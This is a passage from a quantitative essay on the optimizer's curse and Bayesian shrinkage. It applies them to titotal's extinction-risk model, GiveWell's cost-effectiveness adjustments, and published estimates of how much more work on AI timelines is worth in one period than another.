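titotal, who simulated the choice between grounded and speculative charities, also published a model in 2026 of what happens when researchers rank threats to humanity by their probability of causing extinction. Expert estimates of these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the optimizer's curse could be enormous.

In the model, a researcher examines 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with a minimum of one in ten million. The density falls with an exponent of 2 in titotal's notation, which is a tail index of 1 in the notation above. The researcher's estimate of each threat is its true probability multiplied by a random error with a spread of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. The model caps estimates at 100%.

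In one run, the researcher put the top threat at 6.64% when its true probability was 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically seemed to have about a 1% chance of destroying humanity, when its true chance was around one in a million. The median overestimate was about 60,000-fold.

Most of that figure follows from the formula for expected disappointment. On a logarithmic scale, a power law with an index of 1 has a spread of only 0.43 orders of magnitude. The tail is heavy, but 90% of the threats lie within a factor of ten of the cutoff. The errors have a spread of 2 orders of magnitude, almost five times as large. The highest of 100 normal draws is typically 2.46 spreads above the mean, so the overestimate should be about 2.46 × 2²/√(2² + 0.43²), or 4.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 65,000.

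titotal varied each assumption in turn:

| Assumption | Effect on the overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| Number of threats | about 1,000-fold with 10 threats, about a million-fold with 1,000 |
| Tail of the true probabilities | little change with a thinner tail, moderately smaller with a heavier one |
| Error spread | roughly 100 times larger for each extra order of magnitude |
| General bias | still tenfold or more if the researcher underrates every threat 1,000-fold |

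When titotal combined a very heavy tail, ten threats, errors of one order of magnitude and a strong bias towards optimism, the overestimate became an underestimate. The opposite assumptions together produced an overestimate of about a trillion-fold.

In another version, half of the threats were speculative, with the usual error spread of two orders of magnitude, and half were grounded, with a spread of one order of magnitude. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really about a quarter as dangerous. In *The Precipice*, Ord rated the risk of extinction or comparable catastrophe from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal suggests that someone who finds the AI estimate much less certain could accept these figures and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater threat. That conclusion depends on assuming that speculative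 and grounded threats are equally dangerous on average, which people who worry most about AI would reject.

One commenter thought that titotal's parameters fully explained the results. The true probabilities of the 100 threats covered only about two orders of magnitude, while the estimates covered about eight, and the commenter considered the range of true probabilities much too narrow. titotal replied with new runs that used a heavier-tailed distribution and an error spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous. The median overestimate over many runs was still more than 100-fold.

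The formula supports titotal here. If true probabilities had a lognormal spread of one order of magnitude, the overestimate would still be about 25,000-fold, and with a spread of two orders it would be about 3,000-fold. A wider range of true risks makes the ranking much more useful, because the top threat is then far more dangerous than a typical one, but the top estimate is still inaccurate.

The assumption about the errors is easier to challenge. titotal inferred their size from how much experts disagreed in surveys, and that disagreement could overstate or understate the real errors. The commenter added that averaging many people's estimates should reduce the noise, at least if the errors are partly independent. titotal doubted that debate would help much, because a forecasting tournament that paid participants to persuade one another produced very little convergence.

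The model also leaves out errors shared across threats, which don't make any one threat more likely to rank first. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias from picking the top-ranked threat would fall from about 65,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, although the shared error could still make every estimate too high or too low. titotal expects that including correlations would reduce the curse on balance.

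titotal names the power law as the assumption most likely to be wrong. Earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws, but these describe large and small events of one type. The model needs a distribution across different types of threat, and nobody can check that one against a record of human extinctions. titotal therefore warns against relying on the exact factor, and argues that these threats are worth preventing even if they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

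The cutoff of one in ten million also matters more than it seems to. titotal correctly notes that moving it generally leaves the size of the overestimate unchanged, although a cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would limit the top threat's overestimate to a factor of 1,000, since no estimate can exceed 100%. But the cutoff and the tail together give each threat only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true probability above 1%, so the chance that any of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about 1 in 1,000. The model therefore can't be used to show that no threat is really so dangerous, because its assumptions nearly rule such threats out from the start.

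Finally, the errors in the model have a median factor of 1, so they are unbiased only on the logarithmic scale. An error spread of two orders of magnitude is 4.6 in natural logarithms, so before the cap at 100%, even a threat picked at random would be overestimated in ordinary units by a mean factor of exp(4.6²/2), or about 40,000. If estimates were instead correct on average in ordinary units, each would be 40,000 times lower relative to the truth. The ranking would stay the same, but the median overestimate of the top threat would fall from 60,000-fold to about 1.5-fold. That would require about 99% of all estimates to be too low, which is hard to believe of researchers who worry about extinction. But the 60,000-fold figure depends just as much on the assumption that their errors are evenly balanced on a logarithmic scale, and there is no record of past extinctions to test either assumption.

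## Where a sceptical prior comes from and what evaluators do in practice

Every correction so far has needed a prior, and the examples assumed one. Planners and donors rarely have enough data to calculate a prior, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice can determine the answer.

### The reference-class problem

To choose a prior, a planner must decide which cases are similar enough to learn from. In his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky used the example of a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. Its prior could come from other deworming charities, health charities, all charities, everything people spend on helping others, or a mixture of these. He had no figures for any of them. He warned that people who use different reference classes without noticing will argue about the charity when they disagree about the prior.

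In a later discussion on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky said he gave weight to the class of all giving opportunities and judged fields he hadn't examined partly by those he had. The philosopher Nick Beckstead thought Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where donors already know something about how results vary. He found it implausible for charities in general, and he didn't see why it should be shocking if some actions slightly reduced the risk of human extinction.

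David Barry's comment on the 2011 post shows how much the spread of a prior can matter. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for roughly $100, and assumed that only the best 5% of charities in the field do that well. If cost-effectiveness is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the top 5% begins 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. If the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, one standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and the median charity needs 10^(2 + 1.65) dollars, or about $4,500, to save a life. If they span only one order of magnitude, the median charity needs about $260.

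Those figures apply to a charity that nobody has examined. The last two columns below show the case where an analyst has estimated a charity's cost at $100 per life.

| Span of the middle 95% of charities | Median charity (Barry) | Posterior median, estimate uncertain by a factor of 3 | Posterior median, estimate uncertain by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | $4,500 | $200 | $670 |
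| 3 orders | $1,700 | $230 | $620 |
| 2 orders | $670 | $250 | $460 |
| 1 order | $260 | $210 | $240 |

Another commenter described GiveWell's standard at the time as saving a life for under $1,000. By that standard, a donor who knows only what field a charity works in should reject it in the top two rows and accept it in the bottom two. But once the donor has a reasonably good estimate for the charity itself, the prior's spread hardly matters. A wider prior puts the median charity further from the estimate but also gives the estimate more weight, and the two effects largely cancel.

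They cancel only because every row assumes that $100 is a top-5% result. If two donors instead agree that the median charity needs $4,500 and disagree only about the spread, their conclusions differ widely. With an estimate uncertain by a factor of 3, the donor with the wider prior ends up at about $200 and the donor with the narrower prior at about $2,000. People who disagree about a prior should check whether they disagree about the typical case or about how far cases differ from it.

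### Is the remedy harder than the problem?

Christian Smith was in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a 2019 essay on the website Coverage Critic, he argued that the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse is usually unworkable. The term *wrong-way reduction*, which he borrowed from the writer David Chapman, means replacing a hard problem with a procedure that looks simple but requires something nobody has. Anyone with a good prior can correct a rough estimate in one line, but for a new cause whose effects nobody has measured, finding that prior may be harder than judging the cause.

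Christian Smith accepts Bayesian adjustment for organisations with long records of both predictions and results, but he objects to treating guessed priors as equally reliable. When he tried to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) in his lifetime, he thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. A prior chosen this way could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and using it in a calculation makes the result look better founded than it is.

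He also rejects treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Suppose research shows that a vitamin works at one dose, and a programme gives people three times that dose. An analyst who doesn't know whether the benefit rises faster or slower than the dose could assign 50% to each, but would do better to ask someone who knows about vitamins.

Christian Smith's sharpest criticism is of Karnofsky, who had written that his brain drew on many reference classes at once to arrive at a prior, and that he would lose accuracy if he wrote down only the parts he could justify. Smith replied that a calculation needs a prior that somebody can draw or describe, even if they can't justify it. If Karnofsky couldn't draw or describe his, Smith argued, he probably didn't have one, and what he called a Bayesian adjustment was ordinary careful judgement.

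Defenders of Bayesian adjustment answer that anyone can write down a prior, and that disagreement about the inputs doesn't refute the method. They also suggest trying several reasonable priors and trusting the conclusions that hold under all of them. This seems right, and it weakens the objection considerably, because planners can often decide without knowing the correct prior if they know which priors would change the decision and whether they find those priors believable. Planners who refuse to choose a prior are still in effect using one, since taking an estimate at face value amounts to using an extremely wide prior.

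Christian Smith doesn't recommend taking estimates at face value. He suggests assessing an option with several different models, favouring projects whose results appear quickly, learning more about the subject, and preparing society to handle problems nobody can forecast. This advice is sensible, but a planner who follows it still has to decide how much to trust a multiplier of 10, and the formula at least makes the assumptions behind that decision explicit.

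Amodei commented under the GiveWell post that he had done the mathematics to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, and that using it to compute a precise figure was much harder. Karnofsky agreed, and told Barry that the formula worked best as an argument against relying on formal calculations.

Karnofsky told Barry why he trusted the estimates for anti-malaria bednets more than those for deworming. Researchers can measure deaths more reliably than ill health. Nets had shown similar benefits in several trials and national campaigns. Malaria has obvious symptoms, while the harm done by worms showed up only in statistical analysis. Each reason implied a smaller spread of errors in the bednet estimates, but he had no idea how to turn the reasons into numbers.

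That leaves a lot to intuition, and Karnofsky admitted that people can use gut feeling as an excuse to believe what they like. Another commenter cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that crude formulas, which add up a few scores the same way every time, often predict better than experts. Karnofsky accepted this for some problems but didn't see how it bore on his argument, because an expected-value calculation is often complicated and takes guesses as its inputs. Dawes's finding still suggests a modest use for a written prior, since a planner who writes down even a poor one has to treat two similar estimates alike.

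### Limiting the weight of any one model

Karnofsky described his own substitute for the formula in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one model and accepts its conclusion. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes which option looks best from each, and limits the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

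His example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then applies discounts. They halve the vaccination figure twice. They cut the space figure by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts favour vaccination, and by 95% for the weaker record of such charities. Together those cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000, but it is still the higher of the two because so many people might one day live in space. A cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space, but chooses vaccination because all the other considerations favour it.

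Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for decisions mainly because one bad step can ruin a long argument. The economist Robin Hanson justified paying for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, with ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the ten really has a probability of 1 in 100,000, or Hanson overlooked an eleventh condition, the result is worthless. Karnofsky also imagined a drunk person who has thought of an excellent argument for jumping from a height. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can count is safer than discounting the argument, because the person would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment.

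Robert Wiblin, commenting on the post, illustrated a drawback of such limits. Suppose people believe that the solar system is all there is, give the space charity the highest score for potential, and still rank it second. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times as large as people thought. A cluster thinker can't raise the charity's score any further, so its ranking stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking improves typical decisions but fails when the most is at stake, and so may do less good on average.

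Beckstead had a similar worry. He thought one uncertain argument about a nuclear meltdown should outweigh several solid arguments about rudeness and company policy. Karnofsky replied that he limits an argument's weight according to its certainty but still considers its importance. In his view, a moderately certain argument can matter a great deal, and only extremely uncertain ones can never settle a decision. Beckstead also feared that someone with ten arguments for a view would dismiss the loss of one instead of re-examining the other nine.

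Karnofsky tried to state the idea formally in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. Suppose several models each give an expected value e for an action, and each e has an uncertainty u. If the uncertainties are normal and independent, the combined figure is

combined value = Σ(e/u²) / Σ(1/u²)

With two models, a prior and an estimate, this is the shrinkage formula. A model with a very large u has almost no influence unless its e is just as extreme.

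Beckstead tried the formula on two models, one giving 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The result was about 1,089, which he thought far too low because the second model makes a figure that low almost impossible. He would have assigned each model a probability and averaged their answers, which gives 5,500 if the probabilities are equal.

Karnofsky's formula treats the models as noisy measurements of one quantity, whereas Beckstead's average treats them as rival descriptions of the world, exactly one of which is right. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, said that neither can be correct. But when two confident models give very different answers, he thought it more likely that one is badly wrong than that the truth lies in between.

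If Cotton-Barratt is right about such conflicts, averaging by probability is often the better method, but it doesn't limit the influence of an extreme model. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that two timeline worlds have equal leverage, and gives a 10% chance to a theory on which the short world has 50 times as much. If the long world's leverage is the same either way, the expected multiplier is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

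That is above 4, the threshold for someone who gives the short world a 20% chance. If the theory implied a multiplier of 500, the average would be about 51. The planner would be following a theory they think is probably false.

Karnofsky defended cluster thinking partly by pointing out that successful forecasters combine several models. But those forecasters combine predictions, not decisions. A planner who averages predictions and then maximises expected good will still follow the most extreme model, unless that model's probability falls as fast as its predicted stakes rise. To get Karnofsky's limit, the planner has to impose it on the decision and accept the drawback that Wiblin described. That may be worthwhile when the 10% is little more than a guess, but it is harder to defend when the planner has good evidence for that figure.

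Karnofsky ended the post by suggesting that people who can direct a lot of money support several causes at once, even if each looks best only under assumptions that conflict with those favouring the others. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, later called this *worldview diversification*. A funder unsure about leverage can similarly divide a budget between work aimed at 2027 and work aimed at 2035, but someone choosing a single job mostly can't split their effort this way.

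### How GiveWell adjusts its own estimates

GiveWell ranks programmes mainly by cost-effectiveness, so it has had to quantify its scepticism. Most of its models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a programme and divide by the cost. In December 2023 GiveWell explained that it adjusts these inputs one at a time, using other data and common sense, instead of shrinking the final result.

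GiveWell's largest adjustment among the main examples is for deworming. Follow-ups to one trial found that people who were dewormed as children earned 10% more a year as adults. GiveWell multiplies this by 0.13, which leaves 1.3%. No other study has reproduced the result, and the treatment had much smaller effects on things that might explain higher earnings, such as years of schooling.

GiveWell sets the factors by judgement. But if the prior is centred on no effect, each factor corresponds to w, the weight on the estimate, and anyone can work out what it implies about the errors:

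| Programme | Factor | Implied error spread, relative to the prior's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Deworming (effect on adult income) | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| Vitamin A supplements (effect on deaths) | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | about 1 | close to 0 |

A reader who thinks 0.13 is too harsh must believe either that the deworming result is more accurate than the table implies, or that large effects on income are more common.

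GiveWell published this explanation in reply to Noah Haber, whose essay *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* was a winner in a 2022 contest for criticism of GiveWell's work. Haber argued that if GiveWell takes noisy inputs at face value, the programmes that pass its threshold will tend to be those whose errors make them look better than they are. He recommended giving every input a range and running a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws each input at random thousands of times to produce a range of results. He said GiveWell should then judge each programme by a low point in that range, such as the 20th percentile.

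GiveWell declined to judge programmes that way because it would penalise uncertain programmes twice. Another fault of Haber's rule, shared by flat discounts, is that it reduces equally uncertain estimates by the same proportion, however high they are. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 5, the 20th percentile is always about a quarter of it, so 10 becomes 2.6 and 1,000 becomes 260. The prior used earlier for multipliers, centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 3, reduces them to 2.1 and 9.0. Haber's rule also lowers estimates that are already suspiciously low.

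GiveWell agreed that it could remove its adjustments and instead shrink each final figure towards a prior for that kind of programme, and preferred this to using a fixed percentile. It kept its own method because its staff have a better sense of what deworming might do to someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. Tanae Rao, who co-wrote another entry in the contest, favours a more formal approach. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* points out that giving every parameter a range would allow an explicit Bayesian adjustment of the final figure. There is a case for adjusting the inputs and then the final figure, because shrinking each factor of a product doesn't fully correct the product.

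GiveWell also found places where it had not followed its own method. In one model, it reduced the estimated benefit of bednets by 59% in Chad, because mosquitoes there seemed to resist insecticide, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. It had based each figure on an average of that country's tests, although the share of mosquitoes killed ranged from 0% to 100% within many countries. The difference between Chad and Nigeria was probably mostly noise, and may have steered money away from Chad. GiveWell planned to pull such figures towards a regional average or use another group's Bayesian model.

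In another model, GiveWell's figures implied that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar but 36% in Bauchi, Nigeria. But a trial in India had found that the vaccine cut severe gastroenteritis by 54%. GiveWell concluded that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it especially easy to select on noise. The same risk applies to anyone who splits the future into many timeline worlds and looks for the best one to plan for.

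When a model's output looks wrong, GiveWell tries to find out why. For example, a model might put one programme at 20 times the value of giving cash and another at 10, and staff might not believe the gap. GiveWell thinks they should then look for the inputs that produce the gap and change any that they don't believe on reflection. It thinks simply marking the first programme down to 15 would be a mistake.

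In response to the contest, GiveWell decided to publish the 25th and 75th percentiles for key inputs and for some final results. For bednets in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times the value of cash, and the two percentiles were 7 and 27. But it continued to rank programmes by its best guesses, along with factors it doesn't quantify, such as experts' enthusiasm and the charity's track record.

In February 2026 titotal reported that GiveWell still made no explicit adjustment for the optimizer's curse. titotal agreed that adding one on top of the 0.13 would be a mistake but wasn't fully convinced by GiveWell's defence. GiveWell seems to treat two programmes' estimates as equally trustworthy even if one remains far more uncertain after equal scrutiny. That is correct if every input is a proper posterior, since the estimate then already accounts for the extra uncertainty, but wrong if staff adjust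 the rougher inputs too little. GiveWell can't easily tell which is true because it rarely observes a programme's true effect. It says that it may be correcting its deworming estimate too much or too little.

### Which prior suits timeline leverage

GiveWell can start from trials, while someone comparing timeline worlds has mostly arguments. That person can also be sceptical in two different ways. They may doubt that any date offers much more leverage than another, or that people like them can change much at any date.

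Doubt about differences between dates affects the choice of timeline directly, because it pulls the multiplier towards 1. General doubt about influence usually doesn't. Take the invented figures from the start of this report, 10 units of good for a year's work in the short world and 2 in the long one, and suppose both estimates have a weight of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale:

| Prior median for both worlds | Short world | Long world | Multiplier |
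|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 units | 0.32 | 0.14 | 2.2 |

Making the prior a hundred times more pessimistic cuts both estimates tenfold but leaves the multiplier unchanged. The multiplier falls from 5 to 2.2 because the prior has a limited spread, not because it is centred on low leverage. General pessimism about influence may be a good reason to fund bednets instead of AI safety, but it is not a reason to plan for 2035 rather than 2027.

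This does not hold when one estimate is rougher than the other. If the short world's estimate has a weight of 0.7 and the long world's only 0.4, the multiplier is 3.8 with a prior median of 1 unit but about 15 with a prior median of 0.01, because the pessimistic prior lowers the rougher estimate much more. That calculation treats leverage in the two worlds as unrelated. If the same obstacles limit people's influence at every date, evidence that they are weaker than expected in 2027 should also raise the estimate for 2035, which removes much of the exaggerated gap.

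Karnofsky's 2011 scepticism was mostly of the general kind, about the expected value of actions rather than their outcomes. He later illustrated the difference with a naive investor who makes 100 investments, each with a negative expected value, though several may bring enormous gains. He denied that an uncertain probability should automatically be treated as tiny, and said he had long considered reducing the risk of global catastrophes a promising cause. In the GiveWell post on cluster thinking, he listed effective altruists' views on the worst of these risks among ideas he had first resisted and now thought extremely important. He had underestimated how much work lay behind them.

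In 2021 Karnofsky argued, in a series of posts called *The Most Important Century*, that AI could well transform the world this century. *Forecasting Transformative AI: What's the Burden of Proof?*, one of the posts, is about how strong the evidence for such a claim has to be. His argument is compatible with his earlier position. A forecast of when AI will transform the world is a claim about events, so his prior about donors' actions doesn't make it unlikely. The prior does apply to the claim that a particular person can do five times as much good by preparing for one date as for another. Someone can therefore accept short timelines on the evidence and still doubt a high leverage multiplier.

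For the multiplier itself, a prior centred on 1 is a natural starting point, provided that the arguments for and against short timelines go into the estimate and not into the prior as well. The harder choice is the spread. With an estimate of 10 that is uncertain by a factor of 5, the results are:

| Prior uncertain by a factor of | Posterior median multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
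| 10 | 4.7 |

The last row is the only one above the threshold of 4, and it uses the widest spread, which comes from Barry's calculation. But the charities in that calculation were different organisations of very different quality, whereas a planner compares similar work by the same people at different dates. A smaller spread therefore seems more suitable, though nobody has the data to settle this.

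A planner can avoid some of the argument about which prior to use by working backwards from the decision. To clear the threshold with this estimate, they need a prior that is uncertain by a factor of slightly more than 7. Before hearing any arguments, they would have to give about a one in six chance that the short world has more than seven times the leverage of the long one. A reasonable person could believe that, but they would have to give the same chance to the reverse.

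## Correcting published estimates of timeline leverage

Few people have put numbers on how leverage differs between timelines. Delaney lists considerations on both sides and says it is hard to know their net effect. Two publications from 2026 give numbers. Trevor Levin weights coming periods by how much a person's work could achieve in them. In Forethought's note on short timelines, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill estimate how good the future would be if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The corrections below are this report's own calculations, and they use assumed priors and error spreads that a reader may want to change.

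### Levin's weights

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin argues that planners should ask when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out, instead of when AI will reach some level of ability. People have probably made some of those decisions already. They will make others around the time AI first threatens human survival, and others later, when they choose what to use AI for.

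Levin relied on Ryan Greenblatt for the timing of these decisions. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed putting roughly 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This distribution is noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which Levin summarises as a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

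Levin then multiplies each share by its leverage, which he sets at 3 for worlds before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and 1/3 for anything later. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they give 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, which he calls the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage". The multipliers alone move the earliest period from the smallest share to the largest.

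Levin acknowledges that the multipliers have little support. He "crudely" repurposed the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving (CG), a grant-maker that directed over $1 billion in 2025 according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", but that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as those for lower ones.

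That last remark could mean two things. If Levin has weighed everything and would bet at even odds on either side of 3, 3 is the median of his posterior and he shouldn't shrink it. If he means only that his method could err in either direction, 3 is an unbiased estimate and still needs shrinking. The second reading fits better, since he borrowed the number from another question. But the survey respondents may have moderated their answers, and the median of many answers is less noisy than one person's guess, so a very heavy correction could easily overshoot.

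### Shrinking the multipliers

Suppose a planner's prior for each multiplier is centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 2, and Levin's figures are uncertain by a factor of 3. The shrinkage formula gives a weight on the estimate of

w = (ln 2)² / [(ln 2)² + (ln 3)²] = 0.48 / (0.48 + 1.21) ≈ 0.28

The multiplier of 3 falls to 3^0.28, or about 1.4, and the multiplier of 1/3 rises to about 0.73. A planner with a wider prior, uncertain by a factor of 3, would give the estimate a weight of 0.5, making the multipliers 1.7 and 0.58.

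| Period | Decision importance | Levin's share | Share with w = 0.5 | Share with w = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 28% | 22% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 25% | 31% |

(The figures in the fourth column add up to 101 because of rounding.)

One period is clearly ahead in Levin's distribution, but either correction leaves no clear leader. With the weaker correction, the period before 2029 leads by about one percentage point. With the stronger one, the years after 2036 come first and the period before 2029 comes third. Levin's figures imply that work is nine times as valuable in the earliest worlds as in the latest. The weaker correction reduces that ratio to 3, and the stronger one reduces it to about 1.9.

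These corrected multipliers are posterior medians. Posterior means would be the right figures to use if the planner knew the leverage of the middle period exactly and was uncertain only about the other periods. With the stronger correction, the means give 23%, 24%, 19% and 33%, which are similar to the results from the medians.

Which period comes first depends on where the boundaries fall, so the ranking doesn't mean much. Levin chose four-year blocks to match American presidential terms, but he gives 2029–2032 and 2033–2036 the same leverage. Those two blocks combined tie with the period before 2029 on his uncorrected figures (15 × 3 = 25 + 20 = 45). Under either correction, the combined period leads easily, with almost half the total.

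Counting by the year favours the short world instead. When Levin wrote in June 2026, only about two and a half years remained before 2029. With the stronger correction, each of those years carries nearly 9% of the total, compared with 6.6% for each year from 2029 to 2032. A planner choosing a single year to prepare for therefore gets a different answer from one choosing a block of years, and neither answer is enough to decide what to do.

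### The master's degree

Levin's own example is a better test because it involves a choice. Someone is deciding whether to take a master's in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036, after which the advantage disappears because the rest of their CV matters more. Their impact otherwise stays constant.

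Levin compares the options under several assumptions. With a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, they tie, since seven years of ordinary work equal five years after the degree at 1.4 times the effect. With a spread of dates, the degree barely wins. With Greenblatt's decision importance in place of dates, the degree wins more clearly. When Levin then adds his leverage multipliers, the degree loses, because the student would miss the years in which an additional worker helps most.

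In units of decision importance, studying costs whatever the person would have achieved before 2029, which is 15 times the early multiplier. It gains 40% of what they would have achieved from 2029 to 2036:

0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18

The two sides are equal when the early multiplier is 18/15, or 1.2. The multiplier for the years after 2036 does not affect this value, because by then the person is equally effective either way.

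| Early multiplier | Cost of studying | Gain from studying | Boost the degree would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Levin's) | 45 | 18 | 100% |
| 1.7 (w = 0.5) | 26 | 18 | 58% |
| 1.4 (w = 0.28) | 20.5 | 18 | 46% |
| 1 (no difference) | 15 | 18 | 33% |

Levin's advice therefore holds under both corrections. The stronger one moves the period before 2029 from first place to third, and a planner who saw only the new ranking might well have enrolled. But the decision never depended on which period ranked highest.

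The last column shows whose decision the correction changes. On Levin's figures, a degree has to double someone's effectiveness to be worth two years, but after the stronger correction, a 46% boost is enough. Someone who expects the degree to make them 60% more effective should reject it on Levin's figures and take it under either correction.

The margin is also thin. The early multiplier falls below 1.2 if the weight on the estimate is less than about 0.17. With an error factor of 3, this happens only if the prior is uncertain by a factor of less than 1.6, which is rather dogmatic. But with a prior factor of 2, an error factor of 4.7 is enough, and someone who borrows an answer to a different question could well be that far off. The calculation also counts everything before 2029 as a loss to the student, including whatever happens before the course begins. If 3 of the 15 points fall before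 January 2027, the threshold rises to 1.5, and a multiplier of 1.4 is no longer enough.

The importance shares can matter more than the size of the leverage multiplier. If Greenblatt had put 18% or more of decision importance before 2029 and left the next two periods unchanged, the degree would be the worse choice even without a leverage multiplier. Someone who puts 25% there, taking the extra 10 points from the years after 2036, should reject the degree unless they think early work has less than 0.72 times the leverage of later work. Multipliers of 3 and 1.4 would therefore lead that person to the same decision.

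Levin says he is not claiming that nobody should get a master's, though he will probably not return to his own after four years of leave. He notes that a master's is fairly flexible, since it remains useful if the early worlds don't happen. He sees a weaker case for research aimed at a distant and unfamiliar kind of AI, because it scores worse on both neglectedness and tractability. He is not sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from what his weights imply.

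### How large a gap noise can produce

How surprising would Levin's multipliers be if leverage didn't differ between periods at all? Take three worlds with equal leverage, and suppose an analyst estimates each one separately with an error factor of 3. The highest of three independent normal errors is on average 0.85 error spreads above the middle one. The highest estimate will therefore typically be

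exp(0.85 × ln 3) ≈ 2.5

times the middle one, with nothing behind the difference but noise. The top estimate would be at least three times the middle one in about 34% of such exercises, and at least nine times the bottom one in about 33%. Levin's pattern of 3, 1 and 1/3 is well within that range.

This doesn't mean his multipliers are noise. Random errors alone would have only a one in six chance of producing the order he gives (early, middle, late). That order also follows from his two arguments, that early worlds are more neglected and that they are more tractable because less will have changed. Those arguments are evidence about the direction of the difference, but much weaker evidence about whether the early multiplier is 3 or 1.3.

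The phrase "uncertain by a factor of 3" is ambiguous. The earlier correction applied that factor to the multiplier, while the simulation applies it to the leverage of each world. The ratio of two such estimates is less certain than either one. If their errors are independent, the ratio's error spread is √2 × ln 3, a factor of 4.7, which is exactly the error at which the choice about the master's degree becomes a toss-up. Anyone who gives an error factor for leverage should therefore specify whether it applies to one world's leverage or to the ratio between two worlds.

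Comparing more options would tend to increase the overestimate of the best one. A reader of Delaney's post suggested a matrix with interventions as rows, timelines as columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. This is a sensible way to find work that looks useful under every timeline. But ten interventions and three timelines make 30 cells, and if all 30 had the same true leverage, the highest estimate would on average be about two standard deviations too high. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3, the best-looking cell would typically show about nine times its true leverage. Anyone using such a matrix should shrink every estimate before comparing the cells. Rating cells only as high, medium or low, as the reader suggested, would hide the false precision without removing the errors.

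### Taylor and MacAskill's estimates

Forethought estimates how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which is one component of leverage for people who want to prevent a takeover. On its scale, 0 is the value of a future after AI takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future.

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best, and that humanity reaches one only if it passes several tests. They estimated the chance of passing each, given success in the previous ones, and multiplied:

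| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or pandemics | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Empowering people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
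| **Published value of the future** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates both rank 2035 first. Setting aside the probability of each timeline, Taylor's figures imply that someone trying to prevent takeover should prefer the 2027 world only if they could reduce the risk by 29% more there than in the 2035 world, since 0.27/0.21 is 1.29. With MacAskill's figures, they would need to reduce it by 54% more.

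Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the published value is 0.14. With the correct figure, the 2035 future is about 1.75 times as good as the 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times as the note has it. The order of the futures stays the same, but the ratio changes by about a tenth. Rough estimates can be wrong because of arithmetic errors like this one as well as bad judgement.

### Why the ratios agree when the levels don't

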